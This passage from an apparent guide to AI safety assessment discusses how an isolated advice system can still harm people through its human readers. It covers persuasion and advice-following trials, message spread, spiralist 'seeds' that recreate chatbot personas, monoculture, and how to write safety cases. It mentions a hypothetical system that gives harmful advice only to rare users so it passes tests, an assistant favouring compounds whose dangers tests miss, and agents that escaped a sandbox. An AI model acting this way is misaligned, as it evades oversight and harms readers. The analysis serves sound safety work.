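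The study of 707 issues also tested a method closely related to best-of-N sampling, in which a scoring program chose the draft it rated most persuasive from at least 12 for each reply. This raised one small model's persuasiveness from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a much larger model. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. A designer who wants a less persuasive system should therefore check which qualities raise a draft's score.

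### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it.

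In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice. The extra 16 points do not measure how much the AI changed people's behaviour, because the two groups received advice about different things. It may be easier to follow a tip about gardening than one about a marriage. The researchers also did not check what people had done. Some may have reported plans they never carried out, and others may have done what they would have done without the advice.

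Giving the model details about the person modestly increased the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions to give more practical advice had no clear effect on whether people followed it. People who followed the advice had received messages of about the same length as people who didn't, so the experiment gives no good reason to expect that shorter answers would reduce advice-following. However, the researchers did not vary length in a controlled way.

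People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. By an automated rating, more than 60% followed even high-stakes advice. Only 0.09% of the model's messages seemed potentially harmful, and the researchers blocked those before anyone saw them. Otherwise, 22 participants would have received at least one. The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

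A single conversation provides little evidence of how reliance develops. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships every day for five days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another's had their answers to a questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. Changes in how useful, competent and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

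Every participant talked to an AI each day for five days, so the study has no comparison group that did something else. It also excluded anyone who missed a session, and those people may have liked the AI less. But the result fits Oberman's assumption that reliance can grow through use alone, and it suggests that limiting the number of sessions may matter more than limiting personal information.

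Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept impossible uses for a household item when an AI suggested them alongside possible ones. The laboratory could run a similar test by occasionally having the screen recommend a harmless compound that any competent chemist should recognise as useless. If the chemists make such compounds more often after six months than in the first week, they have stopped checking.

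### Novices with AI in the laboratory

Even readers who want to follow advice may be unable to. Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 novices in a biology laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The novices with and without language models started with similar experience, averaging less than 5 on a 30-point scale. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

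These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result offers no reassurance about the systems of late 2026.

Computer-based tasks gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of long virology questions, however, novices with AI did no better than those with only the internet. The two studies used different people and tasks, so their results do not conflict. Together they suggest that people's performance on computer-based tasks can overstate what they will manage to do in a laboratory.

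An isolated system might be safer for a while because its readers lack skill. That protection would weaken as models got better at explaining, and it wouldn't apply to the twelve chemists, who already know how to make compounds.

### Rare harms in ordinary use

Researchers can look for rarer problems in the records of systems already in use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that the AI might distort people's picture of reality or otherwise weaken their control over their own lives. About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

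A controlled trial would probably miss a problem this rare. At the same rate, the 2,302 conversations in the UK advice trial would have contained about two such cases, while 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 daily. Software development made up a large part of the traffic but posed very little risk, so an average over all users understates the danger in conversations about riskier subjects.

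The records also have weaknesses. Most of these cases showed potential for harm, and actual harm was less common. A transcript ends when the person stops typing, so it rarely shows what they did next. Vulnerable users had more conversations with potential for harm, but there was no comparison group to show what would have happened to them without the AI.

### What a test without harm can show

Suppose a developer gives a system to 10,000 readers and none of them comes to harm. If the true probability of harm per reader is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so good a result would occur only 5% of the time:

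(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000.

For n readers, the limit is about 3/n. With a test of 10,000 readers, a service with 1.2 billion users could therefore harm up to 360,000 of them and still be consistent with the test.

| Readers tested, none harmed | 95% upper limit per reader | Possible number harmed among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
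| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,600 |

The developer would have to test 3.6 billion readers, three times the number who use the service, to reduce the figure in the last column to one person.

The calculation assumes that the test readers are a random sample of users, that they use the system for as long as real users do, and that somebody would notice the harm. A one-hour test cannot detect an addiction that takes a year to develop. The expected number of readers harmed is much smaller in a laboratory with twelve readers, where even a 1% limit per reader gives a total of only 0.12. This total excludes people who never saw the screen, who made up most of those who died from compound 417.

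Many harms also happen without AI, so the developer has to detect an increase in their rate. Suppose 1% of people make a ruinous investment in a given year, and the system raises this to 1.1%. The developer would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among 1.2 billion users, the same increase would mean 1.2 million more people making ruinous investments each year.

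The limit applies only to the system the developer tested. In the study of 707 issues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although both had the same name and the researchers believed they were about the same size. The newer version's claims were also about 13 percentage points less accurate.

Tests are weakest against messages that a system chooses deliberately and sends rarely. Suppose a system gives harmful advice only to people who mention a particular detail, and one user in a million does. A test with 10,000 readers has only a 1% chance of including such a person, so the system would almost certainly pass, even if it couldn't recognise the test. Among 1.2 billion users, it would give the harmful advice to about 1,200 people.

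A ratio bound of c relative to the tested model can extend a test result to a new system, even one that chooses its messages deliberately. If the tested model harms at most 3 readers in 10,000, the new system harms at most 3c in 10,000 similar readers. For a single message picked as the best of 12 drafts, c is 12 and the limit is 36 in 10,000. Over seven such replies, c could rise to 12⁷, or about 36 million, and the test would no longer provide any limit.

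## Follow what readers pass on to other people

Readers repeat what they read, so an assistant's output can affect people who never saw it. A chemist reads that compound 417 relieves severe pain and tells a colleague, who mentions it at a conference. The effects also grow when one person decides for many. A hospital pharmacist in the audience orders the drug, and 5,000 patients take it. Many readers can also get the same advice at once. If all twelve chemists read the same wrong recommendation, they may all make the same mistake, and nobody is left to notice it.

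### How far a message spreads

Let R be the average number of new people to whom each person passes a message. One reader leads on average to R people at the next step, R² at the step after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first reader, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

| R | Expected total from one reader | Expected total from twelve chemists |
|---|---|---|
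| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

When R is close to 1, a small error in R can greatly change the expected total. If a survey puts R at 0.9, give or take 0.1, the expected total could be anywhere from 5 to unlimited. "Unlimited" here means no limit below the size of the population, because a real message eventually runs out of new people.

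An average can also hide how a message spreads. R is 0.9 if nine people in ten each tell one other person, and it is also 0.9 if one person in a hundred posts the message to 90 others. In the second case, a laboratory that watched 50 readers would probably see no spread.

R depends on who has the message and when. The chemists may rarely discuss compound 417 outside the laboratory, for fear of helping a competitor, so R might be 0.2. On a forum for people with chronic pain, R for the same sentence might be 3 until everyone there has heard it. A designer can shorten the first message to a bare number, which people may well repeat less often, but a chemist can add her own reasons when she passes it on. Cutting the first readers from twelve to three divides the expected total by four if R is below 1, but it doesn't bring a higher R below 1.

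A ratio bound helps more because the inequality that limits harm also limits expected reach. If an expert's messages reach two people on average, the best of 12 drafts from that expert reaches at most 24 on average. This holds only if both go to the same population at the same time. The bound sets no limit if even one message the expert might send has an R of 1 or more.

### Words and judgements that spread

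Words are easier to trace than beliefs. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. They compared the use of each word that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", with that of a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above the comparison 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

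Use of "delve" in the same podcasts later fell to 15% below the comparison. The decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and the public learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. If recognition was the cause, R fell because listeners had changed, not because of any interface rule.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. A short conversation with an AI can therefore change what someone says to the next person. Neither study gives a value for R, because the players had nobody to pass the word on to, and the podcast data do not show whether speakers got "delve" from ChatGPT or from each other. People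 may also pick up a word much more readily than a belief about a drug.

An AI system can itself spread judgements to the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems amplified human biases, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased, often without realising it. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. According to The Debrief, participants were less easily influenced when the researchers told them the judgements came from another person, and accurate AI systems improved people's judgements.

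The laboratory would create the same kind of loop if its developers retrained the assistant on the chemists' choices. A slight preference for familiar compounds could then become stronger in the assistant's answers to the chemists, even if no chemist had forwarded anything.

In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue that habits people form with chatbots also spread as people interact with each other. That seems plausible, but the experiments above did not track whether anyone's habits spread to a second person.

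### Texts that ask readers to spread them

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting long mystical texts, written mostly by the chatbot, about AI rights and a force called "the Spiral". Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, searched at least hundreds of Reddit accounts and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She called the quasi-religious ideas the texts promoted spiralism. Some users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others shared "spores", which describe one particular character in enough detail to recreate it elsewhere. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* quotes a post that asked readers to spread the message through books, scientific papers, videos and music.

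Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases, the chatbot's character began to organise a project, such as founding an online community. But SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* reports that many of the accounts got almost no response.

The 10,000 cases are therefore poor evidence of spread from person to person. One model was holding similar conversations with a huge number of people and could have produced similar texts in thousands of those conversations without anyone copying anyone else. The shared seeds show that some copying happened. For the accounts that nobody answered, R was probably close to zero.

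Lopez interprets many of these characters as parasites that use people to spread, though she points out that parasitism need not be intentional. A forum post, *persona parasitology*, likewise separates what a character intends from how well the pattern around it spreads. We can explain the copies without settling what a chatbot intends. Text that includes a request to be copied tends to be copied more than text that doesn't, and users who believed they had a mission had their own reasons to post.

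Users moved these characters between different companies' models, which is the most important observation for an isolated system. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the models that received them. A chemist could just as easily copy a paragraph from the sealed assistant's screen into a chatbot with internet access, which the isolation proof does not cover.

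### Decisions that bind people who read nothing

The spreading model counts the people who hear a message, but many more may live with the result. If everyone who hears it is equally likely to act,

people affected = first readers × 1/(1 − R) × share who act × people each one decides for.

With twelve chemists and an R of 0.5, 24 people hear the recommendation. If a quarter of them, six people, act on it and each decides for 1,000 patients, it affects 6,000 patients. A survey of everyone who heard it would count only the six. An assessor should therefore weight each reader's reliance by the number of people the reader decides for.

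Users' campaign to save GPT-4o also affected people who took no part in it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed the older one. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The company later said that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model's conversational style. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

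Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag. Some people wrote that they valued their long relationship with the model, and some doubted its replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had built their work around GPT-4o's particular outputs, and others who wrote as if they had lost a trusted colleague. Both studies describe people who chose to post, so they can't show how common these feelings were among all users. Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family.

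*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The posts are consistent with this, but customers who had just lost a product they liked would write much the same thing. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* mentions a petition with 23,892 signatures and describes the campaign as hard to link directly to spiralism.

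Whatever the users' motives, their reactions helped to decide which model OpenAI kept running, which is the kind of connection that LawZero's consequence-invariance forbids.

### The same advice for everyone

Following the screen raises a chemist's chance of making a compound that works from 5% to 20%, so each of the twelve has good reason to follow it. But if all twelve make the compound on the screen, the laboratory's chance of finding one that works is also 20%. If they each chose independently, the chance that at least one compound worked would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

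Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their work, a shared scoring rule may seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than if independent, less consistent judges had decided. An interface rule can help by showing each chemist a different compound. If each compound had an independent 10% chance of working, the laboratory's chance of finding at least one that works would rise to 72%. The gain would be smaller if the assistant had misjudged a whole family of compounds and recommended several of them.

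Shared advice can also make widespread harm more likely without changing the average harm, so an assessor who looks only at the average will miss the difference. Suppose each of the twelve chemists advises a different hospital with 500 patients and is wrong one time in ten. On average, 600 of the 6,000 patients get the wrong drug, whether the chemists' mistakes are independent or identical. The chance that all 6,000 get the wrong drug is one in a trillion if the mistakes are independent, but one in ten if all twelve chemists repeat the same advice.

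The formula for discounting repeated decisions by the same chemist also applies to advisers who make the same mistakes. N advisers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. Human readers who know some chemistry would presumably make more varied mistakes.

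Consulting several companies' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered "30%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never communicated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when analysts choose a different baseline.

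Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on 179 questions had moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for forecasters' movement towards the true outcome, he found no significant influence. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. We can also learn little from it about ordinary readers in 2026, because the forecasts came from early 2023, when people had had only a few months to try ChatGPT, and from a community much more accurate than any of the three models.

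### Control what happens after the first reader

The laboratory could limit who may read the output, but the other chemists would lose the advice and fewer people would be able to spot a mistake. To check the limit, managers could give each permitted reader a slightly different wording and search reports and emails for those wordings. Finding one in the files of somebody without access would show that the limit had failed. The search would miss advice that readers had put in their own words. Such limits can also move the spread elsewhere. Lopez found that when Reddit forums shut down spiralist posts, users often created their own forums.

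A delay before publication gives the laboratory time to find errors, which matters most when a message would spread fast. If each person tells two others within a day, a false claim reaches about 2,000 people in ten days. But delay also holds back good results. If a painkiller would help 5,000 patients, a month's delay would leave each of them in pain for another month. A month is also too short to reveal an addiction that develops slowly. Managers would know that the delay had failed if outsiders ordered ingredients or started related work before the release date.

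If a second chemist judges the compound before seeing the screen, everyone is less likely to make the same mistake. That takes a chemist's time for every decision, and asking another AI instead may add little. The laboratory can check whether the chemists are losing their independence by comparing the notebooks where they record their unaided choices. If the twelve chemists' entries become more alike over a year, the chemists may have started to think like the assistant even before they look at the screen, or they may have learned the same true things about chemistry. Managers could tell these apart by occasionally showing a harmless but useless recommendation and counting how many second readers object.

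Making decisions reversible limits the damage from a message without limiting its spread. The pharmacist could give compound 417 to 100 patients and wait a year before offering it to the other 4,900, but if the drug turned out to be safe, they would have spent that year in pain needlessly. Some results, such as a death or a published recipe, can't be undone, and others are hard to undo in practice. OpenAI could switch GPT-4o off at once, but its users' dependence helped bring it back, and the final retirement came six months later. An institution should therefore practise reversing decisions, because if stopping a small project takes months, reversing a large one will probably take longer.

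Records of which decisions used the output show what to revisit if the output turns out to be wrong, though they don't prevent harm by themselves. If the recommendation for compound 600 was a mistake, reviewers could use the records to trace it to the spring budget and to the five colleagues working on related compounds. Keeping records takes time, and people who fear blame may leave things out. To estimate how much is missing, managers can pick 100 decisions at random, ask how people reached them, and count how many relied on the assistant but have no record of it.

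Gaps in the records also distort estimates of R. If twelve chemists record telling six new people in total, R appears to be 0.5, and the expected total is two people for each first reader. If they actually told twelve but recorded only half, R is 1, and the model sets no limit on the expected total.

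## Write and judge the safety claim

Records, notebooks and tests help the laboratory only if somebody uses them to decide whether to keep the assistant running. That person needs a safety claim, which is a written statement that a system will not cause a named harm, along with the assumptions and evidence that support it.

### The structure of a safety case

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries set out such claims in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. The setting includes the readers, so an argument that holds for twelve chemists may fail for a forum of people in chronic pain.

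An assessor has to check the evidence for each smaller claim and whether those claims together establish the main one. Arguments from isolation usually fail the second check, because every smaller claim can be true while the main claim doesn't follow.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An isolation proof is evidence only about control measures inside the machine. If assessors rely on AI advisers, they become readers too, and somebody would have to ask how often they follow the advice without checking it.

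### Write the claim in order

A safety claim about a system with readers needs five parts:

1. Name the harm, the people it would fall on and the period the claim covers.
2. State what somebody has proved about the system, and for which version.
3. State what the claim assumes about readers.
4. Attach the measurements, with their margins of error.
5. List the events that end the claim, including a new model, new readers and longer use.

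A safety claim starts with the harm because a writer who starts with the proof may choose a harm that the proof already rules out, such as a leak to another program. Even a claim that starts with the harm covers only harms that somebody thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi raises a similar worry about OpenAI's plans for safety cases, which involve listing the remaining risks.

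OpenAI's plans also include "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The laboratory could ask a pharmacologist from outside the project to suppose compound 417 had killed thousands of people and work out how. She might well think of addiction, since that is a familiar danger with painkillers.

The writer should then mark every line as proved, measured or assumed. A conclusion takes the weakest mark among the lines it depends on, so one assumption is enough to make it "assumed". This keeps readers from treating a guess about the chemists as proved because it appears alongside a proof about the machine.

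### A faulty claim

Suppose the laboratory's engineers write this claim after three months of use:

| Line | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The kernel keeps the assistant's information out of every forbidden partition. | Proved, if the hardware and configuration are as the theorem requires |
| 2. Nothing leaks through timing, power use or heat. | Assumed |
| 3. The assistant therefore has no effect on the world outside the computer. | Assumed, and false |
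| 4. Twelve chemists have used the assistant for three months, and none has come to harm. | Measured |
| 5. The assistant is therefore safe. | Assumed |

The word "therefore" in line 3 makes an assumption look like a consequence of the proof. The chemists have been making the compounds shown on the screen for three months, so the assistant has already had an effect outside the computer.

Line 4 is true but weak. Even if each reader had a 22% chance of being harmed, all twelve would escape harm about 5% of the time. The line also doesn't cover patients or anyone else who never saw the screen. Line 5 doesn't specify a harm or a time period, so no later event could clearly prove it wrong.

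OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a similar argument with a narrower purpose. It lists claims a developer might make about safeguards against a misaligned model, including that the model can't take harmful actions because it lacks the output channels or means of persisting needed to do so. OpenAI offers this claim as an illustration and applies it to a model that causes harm autonomously. The claim is reasonable for the model's own actions, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a model whose output people read.

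OpenAI's other set of safeguards is designed to stop malicious users. The chemists who made compound 417 were not malicious, and the assistant that recommended it was not misaligned, so neither set was designed for their case.

### A sound claim

A better claim starts with a specific harm. Between 4 January and 30 June 2027, the laboratory might release a compound that the assistant recommended and that poisons the people who take it or makes them addicted. "Release" means giving the substance or its recipe to anyone outside the laboratory. The recipe counts because the people who died from compound 417 made it in their own kitchens. The numbers below are invented.

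| Line | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The assistant's messages reach the screen program and no other program. | Proved, given the kernel's listed assumptions |
| 2. At nine each morning the screen shows each chemist one number from 1 to 1,024, and it shows nothing else from the assistant. | Proved separately for the screen program |
| 3. The laboratory releases no compound until an outside company has tested it for toxicity and addictiveness, without knowing who or what chose it. | Assumed, with a monthly audit |
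| 4. The company's tests miss at most 1% of harmful compounds. | Measured: they caught all 300 in a blind trial |
| 5. The laboratory will release at most five compounds in the period. | Assumed, but under the managers' control |
| 6. The assistant does not favour harmful compounds that the tests miss. | Assumed |
| 7. The probability of the named harm is at most 5%. | Assumed, because of lines 3, 5 and 6 |

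The 1% in line 4 is the 95% upper limit after 300 successes (3/300), and it assumes that the 300 compounds are typical of harmful ones. If all five released compounds were harmful, the probability that the tests missed at least one would be at most 5 × 1% = 5%.

This calculation does not depend on how much the chemists rely on the screen. Even if they followed the screen's results every day, the limit would be the same, as long as they sent every compound for testing. The laboratory therefore only has to establish how well the test works, which is easier than establishing how readers respond.

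Line 6 is the weakest part. If every compound on the list were harmful and the tests missed 1% of them, about ten would pass. An assistant that knew which ten could recommend five of them using only compound numbers. The ratio bound allows for this kind of selection, but it is too loose to help here.

The laboratory can make line 6 more plausible by never typing the results of safety tests into the assistant. It can also check line 6 by putting some randomly chosen compounds through the same tests as the recommended ones. Every compound that passes then gets a second, different kind of test. If recommended compounds fail the second test more often than random ones, the assistant may be favouring compounds whose dangers the first tests miss, whether or not anything in it aims to.

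The restriction to 1,024 numbers matters less than it may seem to. It keeps out persuasive text and recipes for anything not on the list, and it lets the testing company prepare for a known set of compounds. But the chemists lose the written reasons, which sometimes helped them spot a poor recommendation. The isolation proof is also useful, because an assistant that cannot change data in other partitions cannot alter the stored test results or the audit log.

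The managers still have to decide whether 5% is acceptable. If the laboratory had good evidence that at most one in ten recommended compounds was harmful, the limit would fall to 0.5%. To reach 0.1% through the blind trial alone, the company would have to test 15,000 harmful compounds and catch every one. Adding a second test that missed different compounds would take much less work. If each test independently missed 1% of harmful compounds, the limit would be 0.05%.

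The claim covers only one harm. It does not apply to waste that explodes in the laboratory, or to a spring budget lost on the family of compound 600. Each of these needs its own claim and different evidence, since the head of the group cannot use a toxicity test to decide whether to commit her budget.

### When the claim ends

The claim ends on 30 June even if nothing has gone wrong. It ends sooner if any of these things happens:

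- The developers change or retrain the assistant.
- Anyone except the twelve chemists starts to use its output, or the chemists use it for a new kind of question.
- The audit finds a compound or recipe that left the laboratory without a test.
- The testing company changes its methods.
- The chemists' notebooks show that they now switch to the screen's choice on more than 65% of the days when their own choice differs.

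The last condition matters even though the 5% limit does not depend on reliance, because line 3 assumes that people will keep paying for tests. After months of good recommendations, they may start to see the tests as a waste of money, and growing reliance is an early warning of that. In the notebook example, the chemist switched on 45 of 90 such days. If her habits stayed the same and the days were independent, the probability that she would switch on more than 65% of another 90 such days would be less than 1%.

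Some companies already have to write down conditions of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a new assessment when a version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier justification. Google may also update a safety case based on what it learns after release.

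OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, but its examples are technical, such as releasing the model's weights. Neither company lists longer use by the same readers as a reason to reassess. It should be a reason for an advice system, because readers can change even if the system stays the same.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of the following conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm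 can be to other people, so the ban can protect patients who never saw the output. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

Article 5 might prohibit an assistant from inventing safety data to promote compound 417, but it would not prohibit one from correctly naming 417 as the best painkiller, even though following that advice led to deaths. The article regulates a way of influencing people, so a laboratory's compliance with it shows little about whether its readers' actions are safe.

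The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy this code.

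### What the companies track

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, making severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. Google would then require a safety case as part of its review before external release. Google calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

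Google treats manipulation as misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do harm, so the level does not fit a chemist who follows bad advice in good faith. The level also refers to beliefs and behaviour together, although people in the petition experiments often acted without changing their minds. The experiments that Google DeepMind (2026) describes also count a model's attempts at manipulation, so they could reveal attempts that no user intended.

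OpenAI (2023) listed persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The company removed it in April 2025 and did not keep it as a category for further research either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

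Under the new version, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but it did not go through them one by one. It also wrote that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions from society as a whole.

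Suppose compound 417 killed 5,000 people over six years. The harm would count as severe, but it would probably fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, because it built up slowly and governments could have restricted the ingredients. Google recommends less costly security for manipulation partly for the same reason: the harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. But slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody is measuring it.

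One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside the company thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological or cyber attack.

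The objection about measurement is weaker than it was in 2025, because large trials have since measured persuasion in thousands of people. But OpenAI asks for tests that closely track severe harm, and a ten-point change on an opinion scale doesn't closely track it. OpenAI can therefore defend leaving persuasion out of a framework for sudden catastrophes. If it does, a good result under that framework is not evidence that readers are safe. Terms of service don't cover this risk either, because a reader who follows harmful advice in good faith doesn't break them.

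OpenAI (2026) brought harmful manipulation back into its published policies on 28 May 2026, when it announced the governance framework. The framework has graded tiers for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release is often a better response than testing before it. Monitoring will catch some influence campaigns, but conversation logs rarely show what a reader did afterwards.

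Another difficulty is that the companies rely on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original comparison, from August 2024, used them. A capability threshold describes a model, so the two laboratories with identical assistants would get the same result, even though reliance was 83% in one and 5% in the other.

### Safety cases for training

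On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models and said it was working towards safety cases. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. They mainly cover alignment, containment and monitoring. thezvi lists headings from the guidelines, and none of those concerns persuasion or the people who read a released model's answers.

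Human readers also affect training, because managers read test results and decide whether to continue. The guidelines partly address this by calling for recorded dissent and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These approvals give much less protection if all three people rely on the same summary. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

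OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) also covers deployment and reports that the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI writes that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a running model from other systems) alone, because its agents got out of their sandbox in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Better isolation could prevent another such escape, but not harm that comes through human readers.

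These policies may soon change again. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework. A safety claim that cites a company policy should therefore give the policy's version and date.

### Questions for an assessor

Vague safety claims are hard to prove wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve companies' frameworks a median score of 18%, partly because their commitments were too vague to tell whether the companies had kept them. Developers could do much better with existing practices, since a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%.

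Any one of the answers on the right should be enough for an assessor to fail the claim and send it back. A failed claim does not show that the system is dangerous. The writer can narrow the claim, gather more evidence or add a safeguard, and then submit it again.

| Question | Answer that should fail the claim |
|---|---|
| Which harm does the claim cover, to whom and until when? | "All harm", or no end date |
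| What did somebody prove, and about which version? | The proof concerns a different configuration, or nobody can list its assumptions. |
| What would happen if readers followed every answer? | "They wouldn't", with no measurement of how often they do |
| What stands between a harmful answer and the harm? | Only the judgement of readers who have no way to check the answer |
| Who might act on an answer without having read it? | "Nobody", when no one has looked |
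| How closely did the test match real use? | Online volunteers stood in for specialists, or one session stood in for a year. |
| How much harm could the test have missed? | "We saw none", with no upper limit |
| Can readers' reactions affect the system's training or the choice of the next version? | Yes, although the claim depends on the system gaining nothing from them |
| Did an AI system help to write or judge the claim? | Yes, and nobody checked its part independently. |
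| Who argued against the claim? | Nobody, or only people whose project needs approval |
| Who will notice when the claim no longer holds? | Only people who have come to rely on the system |
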